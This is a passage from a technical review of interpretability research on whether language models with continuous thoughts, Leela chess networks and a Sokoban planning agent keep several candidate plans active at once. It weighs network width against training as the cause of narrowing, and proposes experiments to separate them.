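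Those two runs produced different texts, so every 50 steps the researchers also processed the same text twice, once with the mixture as the latest input and once with only its most likely word. The two sets of activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

This test was easy to fail because the mixtures were, on average, close to a single word. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about that of a mixture of 96% one word and 4% another. Many combined punctuation marks or formatting characters, which are not alternative plans.

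Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal weights on the 3, 10 or 15 most likely words. By the middle layers, the activations were again close to those for the most likely word alone. Equal weights don't indicate which word was most likely, so the model presumably worked it out from the context. With three equally weighted words at every step, the model solved 94% of a standard set of maths problems, compared with 97% when it reasoned in ordinary words.

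Limited width can't easily explain this. By the earlier formula for dependable readings, identifying 15 equally weighted words out of QwQ's vocabulary of 151,643 takes about 780 dimensions if the word vectors point in random directions. QwQ's width of 5,120 is more than six times that, enough for about 80 words. Real word vectors aren't random, but that leaves a large margin.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested their explanation, that next-word training causes the collapse, by giving equal mixtures of random words to copies of Pythia-1B saved at different points in its training. The entropy at the last layer started near its maximum and fell gradually as training went on. A copy of the model with random weights kept a high entropy in every layer.

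The fall in entropy is weaker evidence than it looks. An untrained network spreads its predictions almost evenly whatever the input, so entropy has to fall as the network learns to predict anything. A confident prediction also doesn't show that the alternatives have gone, because two different plans can begin with the same word. The comparison of activations in QwQ is more convincing, because the rest of the mixture made almost no difference to the vector.

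### Fine-tuned models that skip their thoughts

A model might learn to use mixtures if training rewarded it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut to fine-tune GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. The task was again reachability in a graph, this time written as sentences such as "Every dax is a wug".

They then removed all the thoughts and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible answers. Accuracy fell by at most 1.0 percentage point. GPT-2 was right 99.0% of the time with or without its thoughts.

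The researchers applied the word-prediction step to each thought to see what it contained, and sorted the named entities into four groups: the correct next step, wrong neighbours of the current entity, the final answer and everything else. When GPT-2 wrote its reasoning in words, the correct next step dominated until the end, when the final answer did. With continuous thoughts, the final answer dominated from the beginning. The researchers conclude that the model finds the answer while it reads the question, then copies it from thought to thought.

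The model may still have searched broadly. GPT-2 has 12 layers and a separate position for every token in the question, and Saparov and colleagues found small transformers that used such positions to follow many paths at once. A fine-tuned model could do the same before its first thought. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that they did not investigate whether models carry out the reasoning steps internally. Their result shows that the search doesn't take place in the thoughts, but it doesn't measure how many candidates the rest of the network considers.

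### A mixture in models trained from scratch

For the third group, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small models on a version of the task with only 40 symbols. In the two-layer models, the thoughts favoured the correct next vertex but left substantial probability on its wrong neighbours. When the researchers first taught a model to write out its solutions, the probability was slightly more concentrated, but the wrong neighbours still had a substantial share. So a period of next-word training doesn't always remove the mixture.

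These models' accuracy also depended on their thoughts. Over three training runs, two-layer models averaged 96.0% accuracy with thoughts and 30.9% without. But the gap exaggerates how much information the thoughts supplied, because choosing at random between the two answers would give 50%. Coconut trains the model to name a different vertex after each thought, so without thoughts it may name a vertex that is neither answer. The test on fine-tuned models avoided this problem by comparing only the two answers.

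Deeper models relied less on their thoughts. Eight-layer models trained from scratch were right 83.4% of the time with thoughts and 67.9% without, and the final answer appeared early in their thoughts, as it did in fine-tuned GPT-2. Part of the difference between GPT-2 and the two-layer models may therefore come from depth. A network with more layers can do more of the search before it produces a thought, so it has less need to store a frontier in that thought.

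### How much of the effect comes from width?

The main evidence for width comes from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who trained models at four depths and made the deeper ones narrower to keep each at about 15 million parameters. Accuracy fell from 96.0% with two layers to 72.4% with twelve. But when they trained models of the same four depths at a fixed width of 768, they got nearly the same results.

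| Layers | Width at 15 million parameters | Accuracy at that width | Accuracy at width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 71.7% |

More than doubling the width of the twelve-layer models did not improve their results. Most of the decline must therefore come from the added depth, perhaps because deeper models were harder to train with the same settings. Results also varied between runs. A separate twelve-layer model with a width of 768 reached 91.2%, far above the average of 71.7% in the table.

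Comparing different widths at the same depth gives better evidence. The next table shows accuracy with and without thoughts. The last column assumes that the eight attention heads divide the width equally.

| Width | Two layers, with / without thoughts | Four layers, with / without thoughts | Dimensions per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.9% / 62.3% | 63.2% / 62.5% | 8 |
| 128 | 67.1% / 60.6% | 61.3% / 60.4% | 16 |
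| 256 | 75.4% / 27.2% | 66.6% / 60.6% | 32 |
| 384 | 91.6% / 57.8% | 90.5% / 32.7% | 48 |
| 768 | 96.7% / 32.0% | 96.2% / 16.0% | 96 |

At both depths, accuracy jumped between widths of 256 and 384. Adding layers to the narrowest models didn't make up for their lack of width. No model with a width of 64 or less exceeded 68.3% accuracy, even with twelve layers.

Total size doesn't explain the jump. The four-layer model with a width of 384 has about half as many parameters as the twelve-layer models with a width of 320, but its accuracy was 18 points higher. But width changes more than the size of the vector. Wider models usually have more neurons in each feedforward layer, and their attention heads have more dimensions available.

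Where the jump occurs may also depend on the training settings. In similar experiments, Zhu and colleagues reported 62.0% for a two-layer model with a width of 384, while Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reached 91.6% at the same width. If 384 dimensions were too few to store the search, both models should have failed.

### What do the narrow models run out of?

Even 64 dimensions are enough to give each of the 40 symbols a direction at right angles to the others, so a single thought could contain any set of vertices without interference. Since models with a width of 64 still failed, they must have lacked something other than width.

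The construction by Zhu and colleagues suggests that most of the network's width may go to finding and copying edges. With perpendicular codes, the construction's three blocks take 120 dimensions for 40 symbols. The network also has to track positions. The graphs in the original task average about 36 edges, with three tokens per edge, so giving each of those positions its own direction would take another 108 dimensions. The total of 228 would nearly fill a width of 256, though the network could need fewer because position codes can overlap.

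If so, the number of dimensions the network needs depends little on how many vertices the search has reached. Adding a tenth vertex to a thought would take no new dimensions, because that vertex already has a direction. The network would be short of dimensions, but the capacity claim describes a different shortage, in which each extra candidate uses more of them.

The jump could also be explained by the size of the attention heads. To extend the search, a head has to match the vertices in a thought with the sources of the edges. A single head needs 40 dimensions to give each of the 40 symbols its own perpendicular key. The models have 32 dimensions per head just below the jump and 48 just above it. This could be a coincidence, and several heads could share the work. Training a model at a width of 256 with four heads instead of eight would be an easy test. If accuracy rose, the limit would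 have been the size of the heads rather than the vector that stores the candidates.

Accuracy also doesn't show how many candidates survived. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not count the vertices that each width could hold. At widths of 64 or less, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 points, so these models seem not to have learned the search at all. If they had learned it but held fewer candidates, removing the thoughts should have lowered accuracy more, and most of their mistakes should have been on graphs with many branches. The two-layer model with a width of 256 relied on its thoughts but still made many mistakes, so counting its candidates would test the capacity claim better than another accuracy figure would.

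### Reading a mixture from a thought

Even when a thought clearly mixes several alternatives, the mixture may not affect the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut with CODI, which trains a model to compress its written reasoning into continuous thoughts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with each method, separately for graph problems and school arithmetic.

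They also trained two variants for comparison. One followed Coconut's training stages but used learned tokens in place of thoughts, so the model never received its own hidden vector as input. The other kept the thoughts, but each training stage sometimes included examples from other stages.

After each thought on the graph problems, they measured how much probability each model gave to the vertices at the matching depth. In Coconut, the probability of the correct vertex rose and the entropy fell, a pattern earlier researchers had interpreted as a breadth-first search that gradually settles on a path. The model with learned tokens showed the same pattern. The pattern reversed in the model trained with mixed stages, even though that model still fed its thoughts back as input.

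The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the order of training than on the continuous thoughts. This makes sense because a model that is unsure which step to predict at each stage will spread its probability over several vertices, whether or not it uses them to search.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts from the trained models.

| Model | Graph problems, with / without thoughts | Arithmetic, with / without thoughts |
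|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% / 97.8% | 35.7% / 7.7% |
| Learned tokens in place of thoughts | 95.4% / 95.6% | 26.4% / 21.4% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% / 91.8% | 30.8% / 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% / 80.0% | 41.8% / 25.6% |

On graph problems, the researchers could read a frontier from Coconut's thoughts, but the model hardly relied on those thoughts. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI clearly relied on their thoughts, but the thoughts seldom showed more than one intermediate result at a time. In both tasks, the researchers found no mixture that the model relied on.

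Removing a thought can fail to reveal its influence if the network has another way to reach the answer, so they ran a second test. They gave the model a different problem with a different answer, then restored the original activations at selected positions and measured how much of the original output returned. On the graph problems, restoring the question brought back much of it, while restoring the thoughts did almost nothing. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together brought back the most for Coconut and CODI.

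A third test removed or amplified each thought's component along the directions that most affected the model's loss. On graph problems, removing this component made no difference, but large amplifications changed Coconut's answers more often than equally large ones along random directions. So the thoughts could influence the answer, even though the model didn't normally need them. On arithmetic, removing this component hurt accuracy, while removing components along random directions had no effect.

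These influential directions took up only a small part of the vector, especially on graph problems. The test measures effects on a single final answer, and a choice between two answers may depend on very few directions even if the vector stores many candidates. The result therefore doesn't show that the thoughts had plenty of spare room.

The results on thought removal were similar with Llama-3.2-1B, a larger pretrained model. According to Aswal and colleagues, however, *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) identifies early thoughts as points where an intervention can steer the answer. That would show that early thoughts affect the answer, but not that they contain several alternatives.

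The same caution applies to the two-layer models trained from scratch. Removing all their thoughts lowers accuracy, so the models use something in them, but this doesn't show that they use the wrong neighbours as well as the correct vertex. To test this, a researcher could remove one vertex from a thought and check whether the vertices that follow it disappear from the next thought.

### Thoughts that barely change from board to board

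Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, applied similar tests to chess. He trained Qwen3-14B, a language model, on 12,002 positions with written explanations, then replaced two of the five sections in each explanation with four continuous thoughts. He then used reinforcement learning to reward legal moves and, among those, good ones. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%. The model remained a very weak player, choosing the same move as the chess engine Stockfish in 9% to 10% of positions.

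If the thoughts contained lines of play, replacing them should have made the moves worse. Kshirsagar tested this on 100 positions, before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing every thought with one fixed vector, averaged over other boards, left the share of legal moves unchanged at 48% before training and 58% after. (The 58% differs from 61% because of small variations between evaluation runs.) Random vectors of the same length also had almost no effect. Removing the thoughts reduced the shares slightly, to 44% and 57%.

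Only vectors of zeros caused a collapse, to 1% and 9%. The model never received such vectors in training, so the collapse shows that it can't handle an unfamiliar kind of input, not that it needs the information in its thoughts.

The thoughts also barely differed between boards, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992, but they could still carry useful information. If each thought is a shared vector plus an independent part for each board, the independent part has about 9% of the total length, and the code by Garg and colleagues shows that nearly parallel vectors can carry readable features. Replacing the thoughts is the stronger test, because it shows that the model could choose legal moves without any such information.

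The experiment gives little evidence about how many lines a good chess network can hold. Each stage of training had only one run, and finding a legal move doesn't require looking ahead. The training also never required the continuous thoughts to store alternatives, since it rewarded only the text and the final move. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to produce continuous thoughts for a planning task without putting any plans in them.

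The result may not hold for other tasks. Kshirsagar describes a test on Switch, a model that uses continuous thoughts for maths, in which random vectors of the right length lowered accuracy by 9.5 points. The test covered only problems Switch had solved with continuous thoughts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Several tasks at once

Pretrained models can keep alternatives open in some situations. Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that when a prompt mixes examples of two tasks, such as adding two numbers and copying one of them, a pretrained model can give probability to the answers for both, which is called task superposition. A small model trained from scratch did this too, even though each of its training prompts contained only one task. When a prompt's examples were split evenly between two tasks, it gave each answer a probability of about one half.

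They also found mixed task representations inside Llama-3 8B. Earlier work had shown that a *task vector*, taken from a model's activations, can record which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. When a prompt mixed two tasks, its task vector lay roughly between the two tasks' separate vectors. When they inserted a weighted average of two task vectors into the model, it gave substantial probability to both tasks' answers. For pairs of translation tasks, irrelevant answers also became more likely, but the two right answers usually remained the top two.

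This experiment changed the activations directly, so it is stronger evidence of a usable mixture than a successful probe. The result also means that next-word training doesn't always make a network reduce a mixture to one item. When a prompt gives examples of two tasks, both can be relevant to the next word. In Soft Thinking, the context usually favours one word, so preserving the others does little to improve the prediction. Next-word training may therefore teach a model to keep the alternatives that help it predict the next word.

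Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on prompts that mixed six operations on a number, such as doubling, squaring and adding one. They counted how many of the six correct answers were among a model's six most likely outputs. The count generally rose with model size, although the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 1.8-billion-parameter one on one type of prompt.

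The comparison doesn't isolate width, because models in a family usually also differ in depth, number of heads and total parameters. A larger model may also be better at each task. If a small model can't square a number, the correct square will be missing from its top six no matter how many tasks it can represent at once. The theoretical construction in the same paper uses $K$ heads in each layer for $K$ tasks, while the width it requires depends on the size of the inputs and the examples but not on $K$. This suggests that larger models may manage more tasks partly because they have more heads.

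Once a model has written the first word of an answer, it also tends to drop the mixture and continue with only one task, because its next input contains a single word. A model can therefore have several answers available without being able to develop each one fully.

### Weighing the two causes

The evidence favors training over width as the explanation for narrowing in pretrained models. QwQ-32B was wide enough to hold the mixtures it reduced to one word. Fine-tuned GPT-2 did not use its thoughts, while two-layer models of the same width used theirs. Width can't explain that difference, though depth may contribute to it. Changing the training may also restore the mixtures. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mention a method by Deng and colleagues (2025) meant to do this, but did not test it.

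Below some width, small models failed to learn to search with their thoughts, even with extra layers. For models wide enough to solve the task, the graphs were small and accuracy was already close to 100%, so the experiments can't show how the number of vertices a model can hold depends on width. It might rise in proportion to width, as a storage limit predicts, or only slightly, as noisy comparisons predict.

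A better experiment would keep the number of symbols and edges the same and vary how many vertices the search has to carry forward at once. If each candidate takes up room, narrow models should fail first on graphs with many branches, and wider models should handle more branches. If the room is mostly used for finding and copying edges, narrow models should also do badly on graphs with few branches. Repeating the experiment with models pretrained on ordinary text would show whether pretraining lowers the number of branches a model can handle at a given width.

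## Do game-playing networks hold fewer lines than they have room for?

Unlike a model that reasons in continuous thoughts, a game-playing network can usually spread its plans over a whole board, and its training rewards good moves instead of likely words. Researchers have examined two such networks, Leela and a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, closely enough to show how they handle alternatives. None of the studies set out to measure how many plans a network can hold, so how much they reveal about that depends on the positions they used and what they measured.

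### One line in Leela

Jenner and colleagues needed positions that Leela was unlikely to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept those where Leela gave at least 50% probability to every move the player had to find, while a much weaker network gave each of those moves at most 10%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

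Their main method was *activation patching*. They made a small change to the board that spoiled the winning move, such as adding a pawn, and ran Leela on the changed board. Then they copied the activations of one square in one layer into a run on the original board. If the winning move became much less likely, that square must have contained information Leela needed. Copying the activations of the third move's destination square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to take it from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the destinations of the first and third moves. Copying its activations reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take the move from 50% to 37%.

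An attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing that single connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the winning move's probability by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. Another 78 heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. Leela seems to use them to work out what a piece could do after the third move.

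These results show that Leela uses a line of at least three moves, but the tests could easily have missed a second line. The probe for the third move is given the first move's square and returns a single answer, and it was trained only on examples from the best lines. Patching could also have missed a second line, because damaging a rival line should make the winning move more likely, and the comparison with other squares recorded only the largest drop. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares lines.

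### Two lines in Leela

Cruz extended these tests to longer lines. The fifth move clearly affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, especially when the opponent's previous reply landed on the same square as the player's third move. The seventh move had a small effect, and a probe could decode it from Leela only slightly better than from a random network. Seven moves therefore seems close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead, at least as far as these methods can detect.

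To study alternatives, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Leela also had to give the next two moves of each line a probability of at least 70%, and the two lines had to use different squares. Only 609 puzzles qualified, and the main results come from four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

Patching the square of either line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. The attention head in layer 12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately. So Leela's choice between the two first moves depends on later moves in both lines, which is the best evidence so far that it evaluates more than one line.

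The probabilities of all the moves add up to 1, so anything that makes B look worse makes A more likely. So the effect shows that B's third move matters to the decision, but not that the lines interfere with each other in storage. The results are also averages over puzzles, which could show an effect for both lines even if Leela looked ahead only along A in some puzzles and only along B in others. To rule this out, a researcher would have to count the puzzles in which both third moves matter.

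*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines up to three candidate moves in the newer Leela network BT4. In one position, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but BT4 gives a probability of 35.8% to a pawn capture, 28.8% to the checkmate and 26.1% to another queen move. The researchers traced which internal features affected each move's probability, and report that the pathways for different moves are largely parallel. But their method builds a pathway for any move they choose to examine, and many of the features describe the current board, such as the squares a bishop controls. So three pathways don't necessarily mean that BT4 holds three lines of future moves.

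### Plans laid out on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The network researchers have studied most, called DRC, has three layers, each with 32 numbers per square. It runs all three layers three times before every action and keeps its activations from one action to the next. It was given no simulator of the game and no examples of plans during training.

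Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. A probe given only the square's own 32 numbers did almost as well as one also given those of the eight neighbouring squares. The network therefore stores each step of its plan at the square where that step will happen.

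The plans grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often in several places at once. Making the agent stand still for five steps gave it 15 more passes, and its plans became more accurate. The researchers could also replace a plan. In levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, they suppressed the short path and added the first direction of the long one. The agent then took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when they used random directions. The same kind of change to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases.

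The routes for four boxes are parts of the same plan, because the agent has to complete all of them, so growing them in parallel is not a search over many candidate plans. Plans are alternatives only if they contain different routes for the same box or match boxes to targets differently. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, alternatives mostly appear one after the other, as when the agent tries an obvious route, finds it blocked and builds a longer one.

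### Which plans compete?

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plans without probes. Each of the 32 numbers a layer keeps per square forms a *channel*, a map of one quantity over the whole board. They examined all 96 channels in the three layers by hand and found 59 that store parts of the plan. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing it in the other 37 cut the rate by 10.5%.

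The network extends a path with small patterns of weights called *kernels*, which copy a high value from one square to the next. Some kernels extend paths forwards from boxes, and others extend them backwards from targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually goes straight until something blocks it.

Routes compete when they leave the same square in different directions. In one test level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were visible at first, but the channels for different directions inhibit each other, so the slightly stronger route suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. This is the most direct evidence on capacity in any of these studies. The network had room for both routes at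 its existing width and lost one only because of learned inhibition.

Pruning can weaken a path even when it has no rival. When a path runs into a wall, the network puts a negative value there, and the kernels spread it back along the path. This can also free an alternative that the path had been suppressing. In a 20 × 20 level, the search worked backwards from the target to a fork, continued straight, hit a wall and retreated. The other branch then grew and connected to the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

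They also tested this on moments from 512 levels when part of a plan suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening 85% of the time in channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in channels for moves coming up soon. At a fork like the one in the 20 × 20 level, the network evaluates the alternatives one after another, so a snapshot of its activations could show only one of them.

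The network also chooses between routes crudely. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes for one box into the network's starting activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each ending two squares short of the target. The network completed both, then kept the longer one, which had a higher activation when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network kept the shorter one. It normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, and doesn't seem to compare their lengths.

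### What happens when paths cross?

Two boxes sometimes have to pass through the same square in different directions at different times. The network stores moves due in about the next ten steps in *short-term* channels and later ones in *long-term* channels. Before the first box moves, its planned push inhibits the short-term channel for the later push. Long-term channels aren't part of this competition, so the later push can stay in one until the first box has moved. The inhibition then stops, and the later push enters the short-term channel.

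Crossing paths therefore conflict because of the learned connections between channels, not because their feature directions overlap. Each direction of movement already has its own channels. The time range also acts as a simple form of binding. Without it, a box that reached the crossing could follow the push meant for the other box, producing a recombined line.

With only two time ranges, it is unclear how the network would order three boxes crossing the same square in three directions. Bush and colleagues mention that plans often contain flaws, but their example is a missing step, not a mixture of two routes. Neither Sokoban study reports how often routes recombine. Recombined routes may also do less harm than in chess, because a box can still reach a target by following the first half of one path and the second half of another, as long as the agent can get behind the box to push it.

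The closest sign of recombination in Leela comes from positions that Cruz built by hand, in which two different first moves both lead to checkmate. In these positions, the attention head in layer 12 also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. It showed no significant links of this kind in the puzzles with two ordinary lines. The links between checkmates could mix up the two lines or be harmless, and the experiment didn't test whether they caused mistakes.

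### How do these counts compare with the available room?

The next table compares the alternatives observed so far with the earlier storage estimates, which assume that a square holds little besides plans. The Sokoban estimate is a simpler count, explained below.

| Network | Numbers per square in one layer | Estimated room | Alternatives observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, as studied by Jenner and colleagues and Cruz | 768 | 3 five-move lines per square | 2 three-move lines |
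| Leela BT4 | 1,024 | 4 five-move lines per square | 3 first moves |
| Sokoban network | 32 | 4 separate sets of movement maps per layer | 2 routes for one box, briefly |

Every number in the last column is a minimum. Cruz selected puzzles with two lines, so the results couldn't have revealed a third. Two three-move lines are still far fewer than Leela's layers could store. The six moves land on at least four different squares, so a square has to hold only one or two of them. By the estimate for dependable readings, that leaves room for about 15 other strong features on that square. If squares typically hold many more than that, even two lines could be hard to read, but the experiments show no sign of this.

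Even if Leela has room to store more lines, it could have too few neurons to judge them. Its feedforward layers have only 1,024 neurons, a third of the usual number for a transformer of this width. None of the experiments distinguishes this limit from a lack of storage.

In Sokoban, one set of movement maps needs eight channels, four for the boxes' directions and four for the agent's. A layer with 32 channels could hold four sets, and three layers could hold twelve, if they stored nothing else. But Taufeeque and colleagues found only 30 channels that each represent movement in one direction, which is less than four full sets. The duplicates aren't necessarily spare room, because a kernel can extend a path by only one square at a time, and repeating the maps in several layers lets the path grow faster. Some of the copies also serve as the long-term store.

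A single set of maps can also hold many routes, because routes that use different squares don't interfere with each other. Each of the four directions has its own channel, so even a single square where routes split could record four continuations at once. For two routes, the inhibition clearly sets the limit, not the number of channels.

Storage doesn't limit the length of a route either. The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards. On much larger boards, its plans fade after 10 to 15 squares, even though each added square brings its own 96 numbers. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the activations by 1.2 let the network solve a 40 × 40 version of the level with the fork.

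### Other reasons to hold few lines

*Training rewards only the chosen move.* This explanation fits Sokoban well. The agent earns points for placing boxes and finishing the level, and loses a little for every step, so once it has a route that works, it gets no reward for keeping another. Mutual inhibition between routes also appeared early, after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. That makes it less likely that inhibition developed because the network's channels gradually filled up, though the network could have been short of room from the start.

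The explanation fits Leela less well, because Leela learns to match how a tree search distributes its visits among moves. When the search divides its visits between two first moves, Leela has to give probability to both. To do that, it needs some information about each move, but not two complete lines.

*The network strongly favours some moves before it looks ahead.* *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studies 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. The later moves of the winning line were still readable and affected the output, so Leela can hold a line that it doesn't play. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of those where Leela dropped the winning move in this way involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it solved. Later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and pushing the activations against that preference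 restored the winning move in 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

Random interference probably wouldn't produce such a consistent bias towards safety. These cases therefore fit a learned preference better than the comparison claim that interference makes the network rank lines wrongly. They also show why a network's final move is a poor guide to how many lines it has considered.

The same paper finds that the spread of Leela's probabilities over first moves stays roughly constant from layer to layer, while the ranking of the moves changes a great deal. So Leela doesn't seem to start with many first moves and gradually narrow them down. But this measure covers only first moves, and a layer could give probability to a move without storing any line that follows it.

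In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues trained their probes only on what the agent later did at each square, and the probes had to choose one direction or none. A rejected route therefore counts as an error, and the probes can't show two directions at one square. Taufeeque and colleagues found rejected routes by reading the channels directly. The chess probes probably have a similar bias toward the line that was played.

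*The puzzles have one solution.* Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles with a single winning move and an obvious reply, which removed most positions where a second line would be useful. A network that held extra lines only in unclear positions would look like a single-line planner in such a test. In 83% of the puzzles they used, the opponent's reply lands on the square of the first move, compared with 47% before filtering. Most of the effects they measured were weaker in the other 17%.

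### Which predictions has anyone tested?

Explanations based on a storage limit, noisy comparisons and a learned habit predict different responses to four changes. No one seems to have tested two of these changes on a game-playing agent, although the search for such experiments was limited.

| Change | Closest experiment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Make the network wider | None found | A count of lines at several widths |
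| Train with more unrelated features active | None found | A count of lines at several loads |
| Use positions with no clear favourite | Chess puzzles with two good lines | The same measurement when one move is clearly best |
| Write an extra line into the activations | Two routes written into the Sokoban network | More routes, more levels and different widths |

The test with two written routes comes closest to separating the explanations. The network completed both routes and then removed one. If it had lacked room, the routes should have lost steps or become mixed. It made the wrong choice, as noisy comparisons would predict, but the choice changed systematically with the distance left to the target, which points to a built-in rule rather than noise. The result therefore fits a learned habit best, though it comes from a single level built for the purpose, with only two routes.

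It also doesn't explain why training produced the inhibition. The agent can take only one action at a time, so the network eventually has to choose one direction, however much room it has, and this may be why the inhibition developed. But it could also have developed because two active routes made the next action harder to read. In that case, interference would have caused the narrowing during training, even though the finished network can store both routes.

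Training the same Sokoban network with 16, 32 and 64 channels per layer would help to separate these causes. Researchers could give each network boxes with two, three or four equally good routes and record how many routes stay active and for how long. If interference led to the inhibition, wider networks should develop less inhibition and keep more routes. The test would need several training runs at each width, because networks of the same size differ. An automatic version of Taufeeque and colleagues' channel labelling identified between 28 and 38 movement channels in each of five such networks, of which two to five were long-term.
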